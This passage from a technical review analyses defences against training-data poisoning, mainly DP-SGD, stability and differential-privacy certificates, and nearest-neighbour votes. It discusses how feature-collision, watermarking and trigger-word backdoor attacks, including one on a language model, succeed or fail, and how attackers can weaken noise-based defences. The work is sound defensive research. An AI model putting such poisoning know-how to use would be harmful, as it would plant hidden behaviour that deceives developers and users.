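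where $g_i$ is the gradient of image $i$, $L$ the number of images in the batch and $\eta$ the learning rate. The fraction shortens any gradient longer than the clipping norm $C$ to exactly that length and leaves shorter ones alone. The term $z$ adds separate random noise to every weight, and the noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets its strength relative to $C$.

Suppose a network has only one weight, and a batch has nine clean images with a gradient of 1 each and one poison with a gradient of −12. The average gradient is (9 − 12)/10 = −0.3, so the poison reverses the direction of the step. Clipping at $C = 1$ shortens the poison's gradient to −1. The average is then (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which has the same sign as the clean images' gradients. With $\sigma = 0.4$, the noise typically shifts this average by about 0.04.

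It matters whether gradients are clipped before or after they are averaged. Developers often clip the average gradient, which Abadi and colleagues note is usually enough to keep training stable. Clipping the average would have no effect here, because the average of −0.3 is already within the limit. More generally, *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) points out that one poisoned gradient can move a sum of unclipped gradients to any value.

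Clipping and noise together also give a differential-privacy guarantee. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this guarantee to certify predictions on CIFAR-10 against changes to the training data.

### The gradients of overlaid images

Hong and colleagues chose DP-SGD because they expected poisons to produce unusually long gradients. To test this, they used FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They picked random pairs of a dress and a coat, blended the coat into the dress at various opacities, and kept the label "dress". They added 100 of these blends to the training data in two experiments. In one, they trained a linear classifier from scratch on 10,800 pictures of dresses and coats. In the other, they retrained a small network for 20 epochs after it had already been trained on all of FashionMNIST.

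In each epoch, they compared the average gradient of the clean pictures with that of the poisons. The poisons' average was larger in magnitude in both experiments, especially in retraining, where the network had already fitted the clean pictures and their gradients had become small. The cosine of the angle between the averages was negative, which is the conflict with the clean pictures mentioned earlier, and it approached −1 as the opacity approached 100%. At 10% opacity, both measures fluctuated much more.

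Part of this result would appear without any poisoning. If training reaches a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the training pictures add up to zero. With $N_c$ clean pictures, $N_p$ poisons and average gradients $\bar g_c$ and $\bar g_p$,

$$N_c\,\bar g_c + N_p\,\bar g_p = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar g_p = -\frac{N_c}{N_p}\,\bar g_c$$

With 10,800 clean pictures and 100 poisons, the poisons' average gradient would be 108 times as long as the clean pictures' average and point in exactly the opposite direction. But the same would be true of any 100 clean pictures compared with the rest. The effect of opacity is better evidence that the overlays matter. Comparing averages probably also exaggerates how much longer a single poison's gradient is, because the gradients of different clean pictures cancel out when averaged. This matters because DP-SGD clips each picture's gradient separately.

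These overlays were also not a targeted attack, because each dress contained a different coat and the network was not meant to misclassify any particular one. Watermarked poisons all share one target, so their gradients are probably more similar to one another than the gradients from these overlays were.

For comparison, Hong and colleagues retrained the network on a backdoor attack that put white squares in the corners of 1% of the pictures. The gradients of these poisons were long at first, but by the end of retraining both the length ratio and the cosine were close to zero, because the network had learned the square while keeping most of what it had learned before. Hong and colleagues expect targeted poisons to combine the two patterns, with long gradients that are less stable in direction than those of the overlaid coats.

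Clean gradients are often short during retraining, which makes it harder to choose $C$. If the nine clean gradients in the earlier example were 0.01 each instead of 1, they would add up to 0.09, and a poison gradient clipped to −1 would still determine the direction of the step. With $C = 0.1$, the poison gradient would be clipped to −0.1 and would nearly cancel with the clean ones. A developer who retrains a network that already fits its data therefore needs tight clipping, but this also shortens the gradients of unusual clean pictures that the network still has to learn.

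### Attacks with one poison

Hong and colleagues tested targeted poisoning with the feature-collision attack from *Poison Frogs!* on three kinds of data. They trained each model on clean data for 100 epochs, then retrained it for 50 epochs on the same data plus the poison. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 46.6% of targets in Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, and on 50% in CIFAR-10.

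The 50% is surprising, since Shafahi and colleagues found that a single collision fails when the developer retrains the whole network. But Hong and colleagues' test was easier for the attacker. For each target, they picked 100 base images that were already close to it in feature space, and they counted a success if any of the resulting poisons worked. They also counted a target as misclassified if the network got it wrong after any epoch of retraining, even if the network classified it correctly later. A target near the decision boundary might be misclassified after some epoch without any poison, and they don't report how often this happened.

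They measured the drop in accuracy caused by the defence in relative terms. A drop of 0.48 means that the model lost 48% of its accuracy, so a model that was right 70% of the time without the defence would be right about 36% of the time with it.

| Data and model | Success with clipping alone | Relative accuracy drop | Success with clipping and noise | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
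| Purchase-100, linear classifier | 9.3% (C = 0.1) | under 0.1 | 9.0% (C = 4, σ = 0.01) | under 0.1 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected network | 1.3% (C = 1) | 0.04 | 0% (C = 2, σ = 0.8) | under 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 21.0% (C = 0.1) | 0.48 | 21.2% (σ = 0.4) | 0.15 |

Adding noise hardly changed the success rates. On FashionMNIST, the difference between 1.3% and 0% is about one target in 75. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell much less with noise, but this is more likely due to looser clipping, since noise doesn't normally make a network more accurate. On the other two datasets, the settings with noise had a larger $C$ than the best settings without it. The same was probably true on CIFAR-10, although the paper doesn't give the value of $C$ for that result.

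Even the better CIFAR-10 setting is a poor trade-off, because the attack succeeded on one target in five and a network's accuracy would fall from 70% to about 60%.

Hong and colleagues mention watermarks only in their gradient analysis. They describe the targeted poisons as indistinguishable from ordinary pictures, but a 30% watermark overlay is visible. Their image results therefore cover feature collision without a watermark.

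The linear classifier may be an odd exception. It has no hidden layers, so if they used the record itself as its feature space, the collision objective becomes

$$\min_x\ \|x - t\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{t + \beta b}{1 + \beta}$$

The optimised poison would be a blend of two shopping records, which is a watermark with opacity $1/(1+\beta)$. The calculation is the same as for overlaying an airplane on a frog. But a linear classifier has no early layers to correct, so this still isn't a test of watermarking as *Poison Frogs!* used it.

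### Attacks with several poisons

Hong and colleagues tested attacks with more than one poison only on Purchase-100. Each record covers 100 popular products, and the model sorts customers into 100 shopping styles. Because the data contains no images, the attacks don't overlay one image on another, and their labels don't have to convince an annotator. These results are the paper's best evidence on how DP-SGD handles larger attacks, but they may not carry over to images.

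With clipping alone, the attack on the linear classifier succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping norm. Tightening $C$ from 8 to 0.1 caused a relative accuracy drop of only 0.011 and raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43, which is still very few among 10,000 records. Tightening it further didn't help.

Strong noise stopped most attacks but made the models too inaccurate to use. With $C = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, the success rate against the linear classifier fell to 7.1%, and successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons on average. With $\sigma = 1$, no attack on a small fully connected network succeeded. The relative accuracy drops were 0.748 for the linear classifier and 0.612 for the network, so their accuracy was at most about 25% and 39%, respectively.

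Clipping alone fails because it limits each gradient separately. If each gradient is clipped to norm $C$, then $n$ poisons in a batch of $L$ examples can together contribute up to $nC/L$ to the step, so clipping doesn't help much if the attacker can add more poisons. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds the worst case in a similar way, and notes that without clipping there would be no bound.

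Several poisons don't need to be in the same batch to work together, because their small effects on the model add up over the course of training. Hong and colleagues instead attribute the result to an attack with several poisons putting more than one into each batch. With batches of 100 drawn at random from 10,000 records, however, five poisons would land in five different batches in about 90% of epochs, so this can't be the whole explanation.

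A rough calculation shows why noise has trouble stopping this. Suppose there are $k$ poisons, all their clipped gradients have length $C$ and point in the same direction, and nothing pushes back. Over $E$ epochs, they push the weights $kE$ times in that direction. The noise pushes back and forth at random in each of the $T$ training steps, so its typical total grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of the poisons' push to the noise is

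$$R = \frac{kE}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

The clipping norm cancels out of the ratio because DP-SGD scales the noise to it. For Purchase-100, 50 epochs are 5,000 steps. With $\sigma = 0.4$, one poison gives a ratio of about 1.8, so noise could plausibly mask its effect, but five give about 8.8. At the same noise level, the original watermarking attack, with 50 poisons among 50,000 pictures and ten epochs of retraining in batches of 128, would have a ratio of about 20. These figures are the best case for the attacker, because in practice the clean pictures' gradients counteract the poisons', and a poison's gradient shrinks once the network has fitted it.

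The noise harms accuracy more than the poisons' direction because it affects every weight. The linear classifier has about 10,000 weights. With $C = 4$, $\sigma = 0.4$ and batches of 100, each weight receives noise of about 0.016 per step. Across all the weights, this forms a random vector of length about 1.6. The average clipped gradient can't be longer than 4, and it shrinks as the model learns, while the noise stays the same size.

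Hong and colleagues identify this mismatch as the main problem. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch, because an attacker could influence that average only by controlling much of the data. This change would remove the privacy guarantee, and they left testing it to future work.

Their tests of indiscriminate attacks also show how gradients add up. They trained a linear classifier to tell dresses from coats, with poisons equal to 40% of the clean data. When the poisons were ordinary pictures with random false labels, clipping at $C = 4$ reduced the relative accuracy drop from 0.028 to 0.011. When they used a stronger attack designed by Steinhardt and others, clipping didn't help, and at $C = 2$ the drop grew from 0.178 to 0.217. That attack's 4,320 poisons included 3,970 copies of a single coat picture, which all push the weights in the same direction.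 Fifty different frog pictures watermarked with the same target fall somewhere between these cases, since the poisons are only partly alike.

### Protecting only one stage of training

In the tests above, Hong and colleagues apparently used DP-SGD for both the clean training and the retraining. A developer who downloads a pretrained network, as in the watermarking attack, can control only the retraining. Hong and colleagues separately tested DP-SGD during retraining alone on the linear Purchase-100 classifier, with $C = 4$ and $\sigma = 0.01$.

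| First training | Retraining with poison | Success, one poison | Success, several poisons | Poisons needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.6% | 100% | 1.79 |
| Ordinary | DP-SGD | 17.8% | 61.6% | 2.47 |
| DP-SGD | Ordinary | 16.7% | 100% | 3.47 |

Using DP-SGD only for retraining made single poisons much less effective and stopped more than a third of the larger attacks. A model first trained with DP-SGD resisted single poisons about as well, even when it was retrained without DP-SGD. Hong and colleagues conclude that whoever distributes a pretrained network should train it with DP-SGD.

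They suggest that such a model is more confident in its decisions, so the attacker has to push the weights further. Their evidence is a plot of two small networks trained on 700 points in a plane, a much simpler task than classifying images. The poison counts are also somewhat unreliable. The attack needed 1.79 poisons against the undefended model here, but only 1.08 against the model with the loosest clipping in the earlier test, although clipping should not make an attack easier.

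### Later tests

Geiping and colleagues tested a simpler version of DP-SGD against their gradient-matching attack, clipping the gradient of each batch instead of each image to save computation. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. They had to add so much noise to get the attack's success rate below 15% that accuracy on clean images fell by more than 20 percentage points. DP-SGD might do better, because clipping the gradient of a whole batch doesn't stop one poison from dominating it, as the example with nine clean images showed. They also found that attackers who know how much noise to expect can weaken the defence by preparing their poisons with similar noise.

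*Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for studying how defences interact, also tests DP-SGD against a backdoor in a language model with three billion weights. The attacker planted film-review snippets containing a trigger word among 67,349 training examples, and the developer used DP-SGD to train a small set of weights added to the model.

| Planted examples | Success without defence | Success, ε = 8 | Success, ε = 1 |
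|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The smallest of these attacks used 0.1% of the training data, the same share as 50 watermarked pictures in CIFAR-10. DP-SGD nearly eliminated it, but reduced accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points at ε = 8 and 6 points at ε = 1. This is much more encouraging than the results on shopping records. However, the attack was a backdoor activated by a trigger word, so the result may not apply to attacks that use watermarks to target a single input. The number of planted examples mattered far more than ε, although a smaller ε requires more noise.

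That pattern suggests that clipping provided most of the protection. *Amulet* cites an earlier analysis that credits clipping alone, and another that found private models can be easier to poison than undefended ones. Both analyses used convex models or small networks. Geiping and colleagues, by contrast, read Hong and colleagues as saying that the protection comes from the noise. The disagreement may come from differences in the number of poisons, since clipping seems to be enough against one poison but not against many.

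For DP-SGD to work as a defence, the clipping and noise must also be applied to the gradients from the attacker's examples. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studies federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and send in their own updates. When there was no other defence, attackers who skipped the clipping and noise planted a backdoor with a success rate close to 100%, while those who applied them did much worse. A developer who trains on scraped pictures doesn't have this problem, because the developer's own training program clips every gradient.

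### The current cost in accuracy

Private training has improved considerably since Hong and colleagues' tests. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) lists the best published results. Private networks trained from random weights reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, but only 39.2% on ImageNet. Networks pretrained on public images reached 96.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. Bao and Bindschaedler also tried 11 of the newer techniques on other data and models, and only seven fully delivered the improvements originally reported. Each epoch of private training also takes 10 to 30 times as long as with ordinary SGD.

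The good results with pretraining depend on public pictures that resemble the developer's own. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on ImageNet and retrained it privately at ε = 1, reaching 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On photographs of the retina, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%, a network of the same design scored 83.6% without privacy, 80.8% at ε = 8 and 69.3% at ε = 1.

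In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) report 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 when training from random weights, compared with 56.4% for an earlier DP-SGD result and more than 95% without privacy. Their method protects the images but not the labels, and it adds noise to the network's output probabilities instead of to the gradients. The result is therefore not evidence that clipping gradients and adding noise to them now reduces accuracy by that much less.

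A developer who wants to prevent poisoning but doesn't need privacy can use less noise than these results required. Hong and colleagues reduced the success of single poisons even in some settings with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. With today's pretrained networks and training methods, the loss of accuracy in their CIFAR-10 tests would probably be much smaller than 0.15.

At a fixed ε, the ratio $R$ depends on the number of poisons, not on the batch size or the number of epochs. Larger batches help the clean pictures stand out from the noise, and they would help the poisons too if $\sigma$ stayed the same, because taking fewer steps per epoch raises $R$. But by Abadi and colleagues' formula, the developer must then increase $\sigma$ to keep the same ε, which cancels the rise in $R$.

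## What stability and differential privacy guarantee for a single target

Unlike an experiment, a theorem about the training algorithm can cover every possible set of k poisons, watermarked or not. Each theorem in this section assumes a limit on how much one training example can influence the result, and bounds the combined influence of k examples.

### Uniform stability

A learner is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing any one training example changes its loss at any point by at most β. For all training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and every labelled point $z$,

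$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S), z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S'), z)\big] \le \beta$$

where $A(S)$ is the classifier trained on $S$ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random choices made in training.

Replacing one training example raises the loss on the target by at most β, so replacing k examples one at a time raises it by at most kβ. Suppose β = 0.002, training is deterministic, and the target's loss must rise by 0.15 before the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker then needs at least 0.15/0.002 = 75 poisons, more than the 50 in the watermarking attack. If the attacker adds pictures instead of replacing them, β must limit the effect of adding one.

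A gap of 0.15 is small. With the usual logarithmic loss, a classifier can't mislabel a picture while it gives the true class a probability above one half, which means a loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. If the target's loss is 0.15 below that threshold, the classifier gives its true class a probability of only 58%. At 90%, the gap is 0.59 and the attacker needs at least 294 poisons.

The guarantee is weaker when training is random, because β then limits only the change in the target's average loss across runs. Every run that mislabels the target has a loss of at least 0.69 on it, so the share of such runs is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. For the 90% target, 50 poisons could raise the average loss from 0.105 to 0.205, which would allow up to 30% of runs to mislabel it.

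### Which learners are stable

Linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights have useful bounds. Take N examples, a convex loss whose slope with respect to the weights never exceeds C, and the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$. Replacing one example changes the slope of the average loss by at most 2C/N. The penalty makes the slope grow by at least μ for every unit of distance from the minimum, so the new minimum lies at most 2C/(μN) from the old one. Over that distance, the loss at any point changes by at most

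$$\beta = \frac{2C^2}{\mu N}$$

For a two-class logistic classifier with feature vectors of length 1 or less, C is 1. With 50,000 examples and μ = 0.02, β is 0.002, as in the example above. With the 1,800 pictures of the dog-versus-fish experiment, β would be 0.056, and three poisons might be enough to close a gap of 0.15.

A stronger penalty lowers β, but it also shrinks the gap by making the classifier less confident. With μ = 0.02 and features of this length, the classifier cannot assign any image a probability above 98%.

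Without a penalty, the bound depends on how long training lasts. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical result for gradient descent on a convex loss as β = 2ηC²T/N, for T steps at learning rate η. If each step uses one picture, T/N is the number of passes through the data. A hundred passes at a learning rate of 0.01, as in the dog-versus-fish experiment, would give β = 2 even with C = 1. A single poison could then overturn a nearly certain prediction, as one did in that experiment.

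Deep networks usually lack useful stability bounds. Their loss is not convex, so a gradient step can push two slightly different sets of weights further apart. If each step can increase the distance by 10%, a hundred steps can increase it almost 14,000-fold.

No proof can give a small β for a network that fits every training label. If the target, with the attacker's label, replaces one training picture, the network will learn that label. The loss on the target's true label then rises from nearly zero to more than 0.69, so β must be about that large. A watermarking attacker can't use this poison, since an annotator would correct the label, but uniform stability has to hold for every possible replacement.

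Boudou and colleagues also ask how stable training remains when some of the data are already poisoned. They consider n workers with m examples each, f of whom have poisoned their data. At each step, a server averages the n − f gradients that agree best with one another. For convex losses, they prove

$$\beta \le 2\eta C^2 T\left(\frac{f}{n-f} + \frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right)$$

and show that, up to a constant factor, no better bound is possible. The bracket equals (fm + 1)/((n − f)m). With one poisoned worker in 100 and 500 examples each, replacing one honest example can thus do about as much as replacing 501 examples could without the poisoned worker.

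This happens because the server chooses which gradients to average. Suppose three workers send gradients of 0, −1 and 0.999, and the server averages the two closest, 0 and 0.999. If changing one honest example moves the first worker's gradient from 0 to −0.002, the closest pair becomes −0.002 and −1, and training moves in the opposite direction. A filter meant to exclude poisons can therefore make a learner more sensitive to changes in honest data. Boudou and colleagues hold the poison fixed and measure the effect of changing one honest example, so k times their β would not bound the effect of k poisons on a target.

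### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the probabilities of the possible outcomes of training. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and every set K of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D') \in K] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in K] + \delta$$

Let K contain every network that gives the target the attacker's label, and let p be the chance of getting such a network without poisons. If δ is zero, the first poison can multiply this chance by at most $e^\varepsilon$, the second can do so again, and after k poisons

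$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds}] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,p$$

The argument does not depend on convexity, so it also applies to deep networks. With p = 5% and ε = 0.1, the limit is 13.6% at 10 poisons and 36.9% at 20. At 30 it exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee against the watermarking attack, which uses 50.

Applying the definition in the other direction shows that the attack fails with probability at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}(1-p)$. This bound stays above zero, but it falls to 4.7% at 30 poisons and 0.6% at 50, which is too low to help in practice.

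To keep the bound at 50% against 50 poisons, the developer would need an ε of about 0.046. The private image classifiers with the best published accuracy have an ε of 1 or 8. At p = 5%, the bound exceeds 100% with three poisons when ε = 1 and with one poison when ε = 8, so it no longer limits the attack's success rate.

A nonzero δ makes little difference as long as kε is small. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for its effect. With k poisons, δ adds at most $\delta(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ to the limit. For δ = 0.00001, ε = 0.1 and 10 poisons, the increase is less than 0.02 percentage points.

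Stronger privacy can weaken the guarantee, because the added noise also makes the classifier less accurate. If halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 raised p from 5% to 10%, the limit at 10 poisons would rise from 13.6% to 16.5%. Xie and colleagues observed this trade-off in federated learning, where the number of predictions they could certify rose with moderately strong privacy but fell when privacy was very strong.

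### Attacks on private learners

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved these limits in a more general form. They score each trained model by how far it is from what the attacker wants. If the average score J can't be negative, changing k examples can reduce it to no less than $e^{-k\varepsilon}J$. Dividing J by τ therefore takes at least (ln τ)/ε changes. With ε = 0.1, the attacker needs at least 7 changes to halve J and 24 to cut it to a tenth.

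They then attacked two kinds of private linear model, one with noise added to the function that training minimises and one with noise added to the finished weights. The attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the noise actually drawn, and used gradient descent to alter up to k examples.

Ma and colleagues tested attacks on 317 artificial points in a plane, with ε = 0.1. Altering 10 points did not significantly reduce the attacker's cost function, but the attacks became more effective as the number of altered points rose from 20 to 100.

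They also used the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, again with ε = 0.1, and tried to make the model classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. They counted the attack as successful because the average loss on the false labels fell below 0.69. This is a modest criterion, since some patients may still have received the right label in many runs.

The test closest to single-target poisoning used data on 1,598 red wines, and the attacker wanted the model to predict a high quality for one poor wine. With ε = 1, altering the records of 100 wines (6.3% of the data) brought both kinds of model considerably closer to that goal. None of these tests used images or clean-label poisons.

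In all of them, the attacks achieved less than the theory allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may have been too weak, or that the bound is loose because it ignores how the particular learner works. With 100 poisons and ε = 0.1, the bound allows a 22,000-fold reduction in the attacker's cost, so a gap is unsurprising. Xie and colleagues found that their own bounds on this cost were generally tight when there were few poisons or the attack was strong, so weak attacks probably explain part of the gap.

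Ma and colleagues also varied ε from 0.1 to 0.5 with 100 poisons, and the cost moved closer to the bound as ε grew. This shows that the attack gets easier with less noise, which is what a larger ε means. It doesn't show that the bound predicts the attack's strength, because when the cost can't be negative, the bound is practically zero at all these values.

### Better guarantees for DP-SGD

A single ε also describes the noise in DP-SGD rather crudely. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* presents certificates based on the smallest possible δ for every ε, calculated directly for k added or removed examples. At the noise levels in its experiments, DP-SGD behaves almost like a simpler algorithm that adds Gaussian noise without drawing random batches. Under this approximation, the limit becomes

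$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds}] \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + R\big), \qquad R = \frac{kE}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and R is the previous section's ratio of the poisons' push to the noise, for k poisons, E epochs, T steps and noise multiplier σ.

The experiments used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, retrained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 3 and batches of 128. After eight epochs, each poison adds about 0.048 to R. For a target with p = 5%, the formula limits the attack's chance of success to 12% at 10 poisons, 42% at 30 and 77% at 50. With up to 34 poisons, most networks trained this way must still classify the target correctly. For a target with p = 0.5%, this is still true at 50 poisons.

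This is close to the setting of the watermarking attack. The certificate covers poisons in the retraining data but not in the pretraining data. It applies to the majority label across many trained networks, so the developer has to train many of them to estimate p.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also corrects earlier DP-SGD certificates by Liu and others. Their proof assumed that r poisons in the same batch could shift the sum of the clipped gradients no further than one poison could, but they can shift it r times as far.

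### Guarantees about models and guarantees about labels

Total-variation (TV) stability bounds the change in a probability by a difference instead of the factor $e^\varepsilon$. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang et al., 2022) defines a training algorithm as δ-TV stable if replacing one example changes the probability of any set of models by at most δ. After k replacements, the attack's chance of success is at most p + kδ.

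Kulynych and colleagues prove that an ε-differentially private learner is TV-stable with δ = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), and that no smaller value works in general. For ε = 0.1, δ is about 0.05. With p = 5% and 10 poisons, TV stability would limit the attack's success to 55%, while using differential privacy directly would limit it to 13.6%. The direct bound is multiplicative, which makes it much tighter for a target that the learner rarely gets wrong.

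A learner can also be TV-stable without adding noise. If it picks 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures at random and trains only on those, a replaced picture has a 1% chance of affecting the trained network, so δ is 0.01. Fifty poisons can then raise the attack's chance of success by at most 50 percentage points. A tighter limit is about 40 points, because the sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one poison. But a network trained on so few pictures would make many more mistakes even without poisoning.

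Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, define prediction stability, which concerns the labels themselves. A learner has it with parameters η and σ if

$$\Pr_{S,\,x}\big[\text{some } S' \text{ within } \eta N \text{ replacements of } S \text{ gives } x \text{ another label}\big] \le \sigma$$

The attacker can look at the test point x before choosing what to replace. If σ is 3% and the learner misclassifies 5% of points without poisoning, the attacker can raise the total error to at most 8%. The learner must be accurate as well as stable, because even a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly stable.

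| Property | What it limits | Limit for k poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | Average loss on every point | Rises by at most kβ |
| Differential privacy | Probability of every set of models, by a factor | Attack succeeds with probability at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p$ |
| Total-variation stability | Probability of every set of models, by a difference | Attack succeeds with probability at most p + kδ |
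| Prediction stability | Share of points whose label an attacker can change | At most σ, if k ≤ ηN |

Prediction stability allows the attacker to change the predicted labels of a share σ of points, which may include the chosen target. The other three properties hold for every target, but they guarantee little for a target that the learner often misclassifies even without poisoning.

Average-case stability gives a chosen target even less protection. Hanneke and colleagues point out that in the classical version, a random new example replaces an old one, without regard to the test point. Suppose a classifier gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbour in a training set of 50,000 pictures. Replacing one at random changes the nearest neighbour of a random test picture with a probability of at most 2 in 50,000, or 0.004%, so the classifier is extremely stable by this measure. But an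 attacker who knows the target can control its label with a single picture that has the desired label and is closer to the target than any other, which is the kind of picture feature collision produces.

### Why weak guarantees can come with strong protection

DP-SGD can block attacks even when its ε is too large for a useful theoretical guarantee. In *Amulet*'s test with a language model, for example, DP-SGD nearly eliminated the smallest backdoor attack at ε = 8, although the guarantee at that ε still allows a single example to make an outcome nearly 3,000 times as likely.

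The theory has to allow for the worst possible training set and the worst possible poisons. As in the calculation of R, it assumes that all the poisons push in the same direction at full strength and that nothing counteracts them. The standard analysis also assumes that an attacker can see the weights after every step. A watermarking attacker never sees these weights, has to make the poisons before training starts, and must use pictures that an annotator will label as intended. The clean pictures also counteract the poisons.

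Clipping without noise has no finite ε, because the outcome of training can reveal with certainty that an example was in the training data. Yet in Hong and colleagues' FashionMNIST test, nearly all attacks with a single poison failed against clipping alone.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests of private models have also found that attackers achieve less than differential privacy would allow. Kulynych and colleagues added noise to gradients without any formal privacy guarantee and still found that models behaved more alike on training and test data. They used unpoisoned data, so their result only suggests what noise might do against poisons.

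The observed protection lasts only until someone finds a better attack. Geiping and colleagues, for instance, showed that attackers could weaken a noise-based defence by preparing their poisons with similar noise. A proved limit would still hold against such attackers.

### Certificates for ordinary training

Another way to narrow the gap is to analyse the actual training run instead of the worst possible one. Sosnin and colleagues extend their earlier work on certified gradient-based training by calculating, at every step, a range for each weight that contains every value the permitted poisons could produce. If all the networks within the final ranges give the target the same label, no permitted attack can change that label.

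In the previous section's one-weight network, clipping keeps the poison's gradient between −1 and 1, so the average gradient of the batch is between 0.8 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves by 0.08 to 0.1, so its range is 0.02 wide after one step. If the clean gradients stayed the same, the range would be 2 wide after 100 steps. In a real network, the clean gradients depend on the weights, so the ranges can grow much faster.

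The method is sound but incomplete, meaning every certificate is correct but some safe predictions don't get one. It works without added noise or a large collection of models, and it can cover poisons with arbitrary pixels and labels, including watermarked ones. It assumes the attacker knows the starting weights and everything else about the training, so it covers stronger attackers than the one in *Poison Frogs!*.

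*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a certificate for ordinary training that is complete as well as sound, so if it can't certify a prediction, some permitted set of poisons can change that prediction. The method expresses certification as a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The time needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with their size, so exact answers are probably realistic only for small models.

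For linear classifiers, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* offers a compromise that requires less computation. It approximates the number of training labels an attacker would have to change to alter the prediction for one chosen test point. Splitting the training set into parts yields a lower bound on this number, and a modified learning procedure that searches for a successful attack yields an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, the developer knows almost exactly how robust that prediction is. But the result doesn't cover watermarking, which changes the images but not their labels.

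## Learners that decide by vote, and how they compare with neural networks

Certificates against poisoning are hard to compute for ordinary training because one poisoned picture can affect every weight in the network. When the learner decides by majority vote and each training picture can influence only one vote, a certificate can be computed by counting votes.

### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) stores the training pictures without learning anything from them. To classify a new picture, it finds the k stored pictures closest to it and returns their most common label. The Deep k-NN filter uses the same kind of vote, but only to choose training data for a network.

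Gao and colleagues prove exactly how many training examples an attacker must replace to overturn a correct prediction. The margin is the number of votes for the correct label minus the number for the runner-up. The attacker then needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{\text{margin}}{2} \right\rceil$$

replacements, which is half the margin, rounded up. One replacement changes at most one neighbour, so it can take one vote from the correct label and give one to the runner-up. An attacker who relabels neighbours achieves this every time, so no better guarantee is possible.

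Suppose k is 101, and 80 of the target's neighbours are airplanes and 21 are frogs. The margin is 59, so the attacker needs to replace 30 airplanes with frogs. After 29 replacements, the vote is still 51 to 50 for "airplane", and the thirtieth makes it 51 to 50 for "frog". A clean-label attacker can't relabel the airplanes, and has to add frog pictures that are closer to the target than its 101st neighbour. Each added picture pushes out the most distant neighbour, so 30 could be enough, but only if all the neighbours pushed out are airplanes.

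A faint watermark doesn't bring a frog very close. A short calculation, which does not come from Gao and colleagues or any of the other published papers, shows this. For a target $t$, a base image $b$ and an opacity $\gamma$, the blend $b'$ satisfies

$$b' - t = \gamma t + (1-\gamma) b - t = (1-\gamma)(b - t)$$

so its pixel distance from the target is $(1-\gamma)$ times that of the base image. A 30% overlay closes only 30% of the gap. If the frog was 20 units from the target and the 101st neighbour is at 12, the poison ends up at 14 and has no vote. Fifty such poisons would have no effect at all. The attacker would need an opacity above 40%, or frogs that were already within about 17 units. A larger k lets in more distant pictures, but it also makes each vote count for less.

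The calculation fails in the feature space of a neural network, because blending two images does not blend their features. The collision algorithm is designed to put poisons next to the target in that space, so they would probably all get a vote. But each would still have only one vote, so 50 poisons could reduce the margin by at most 100.

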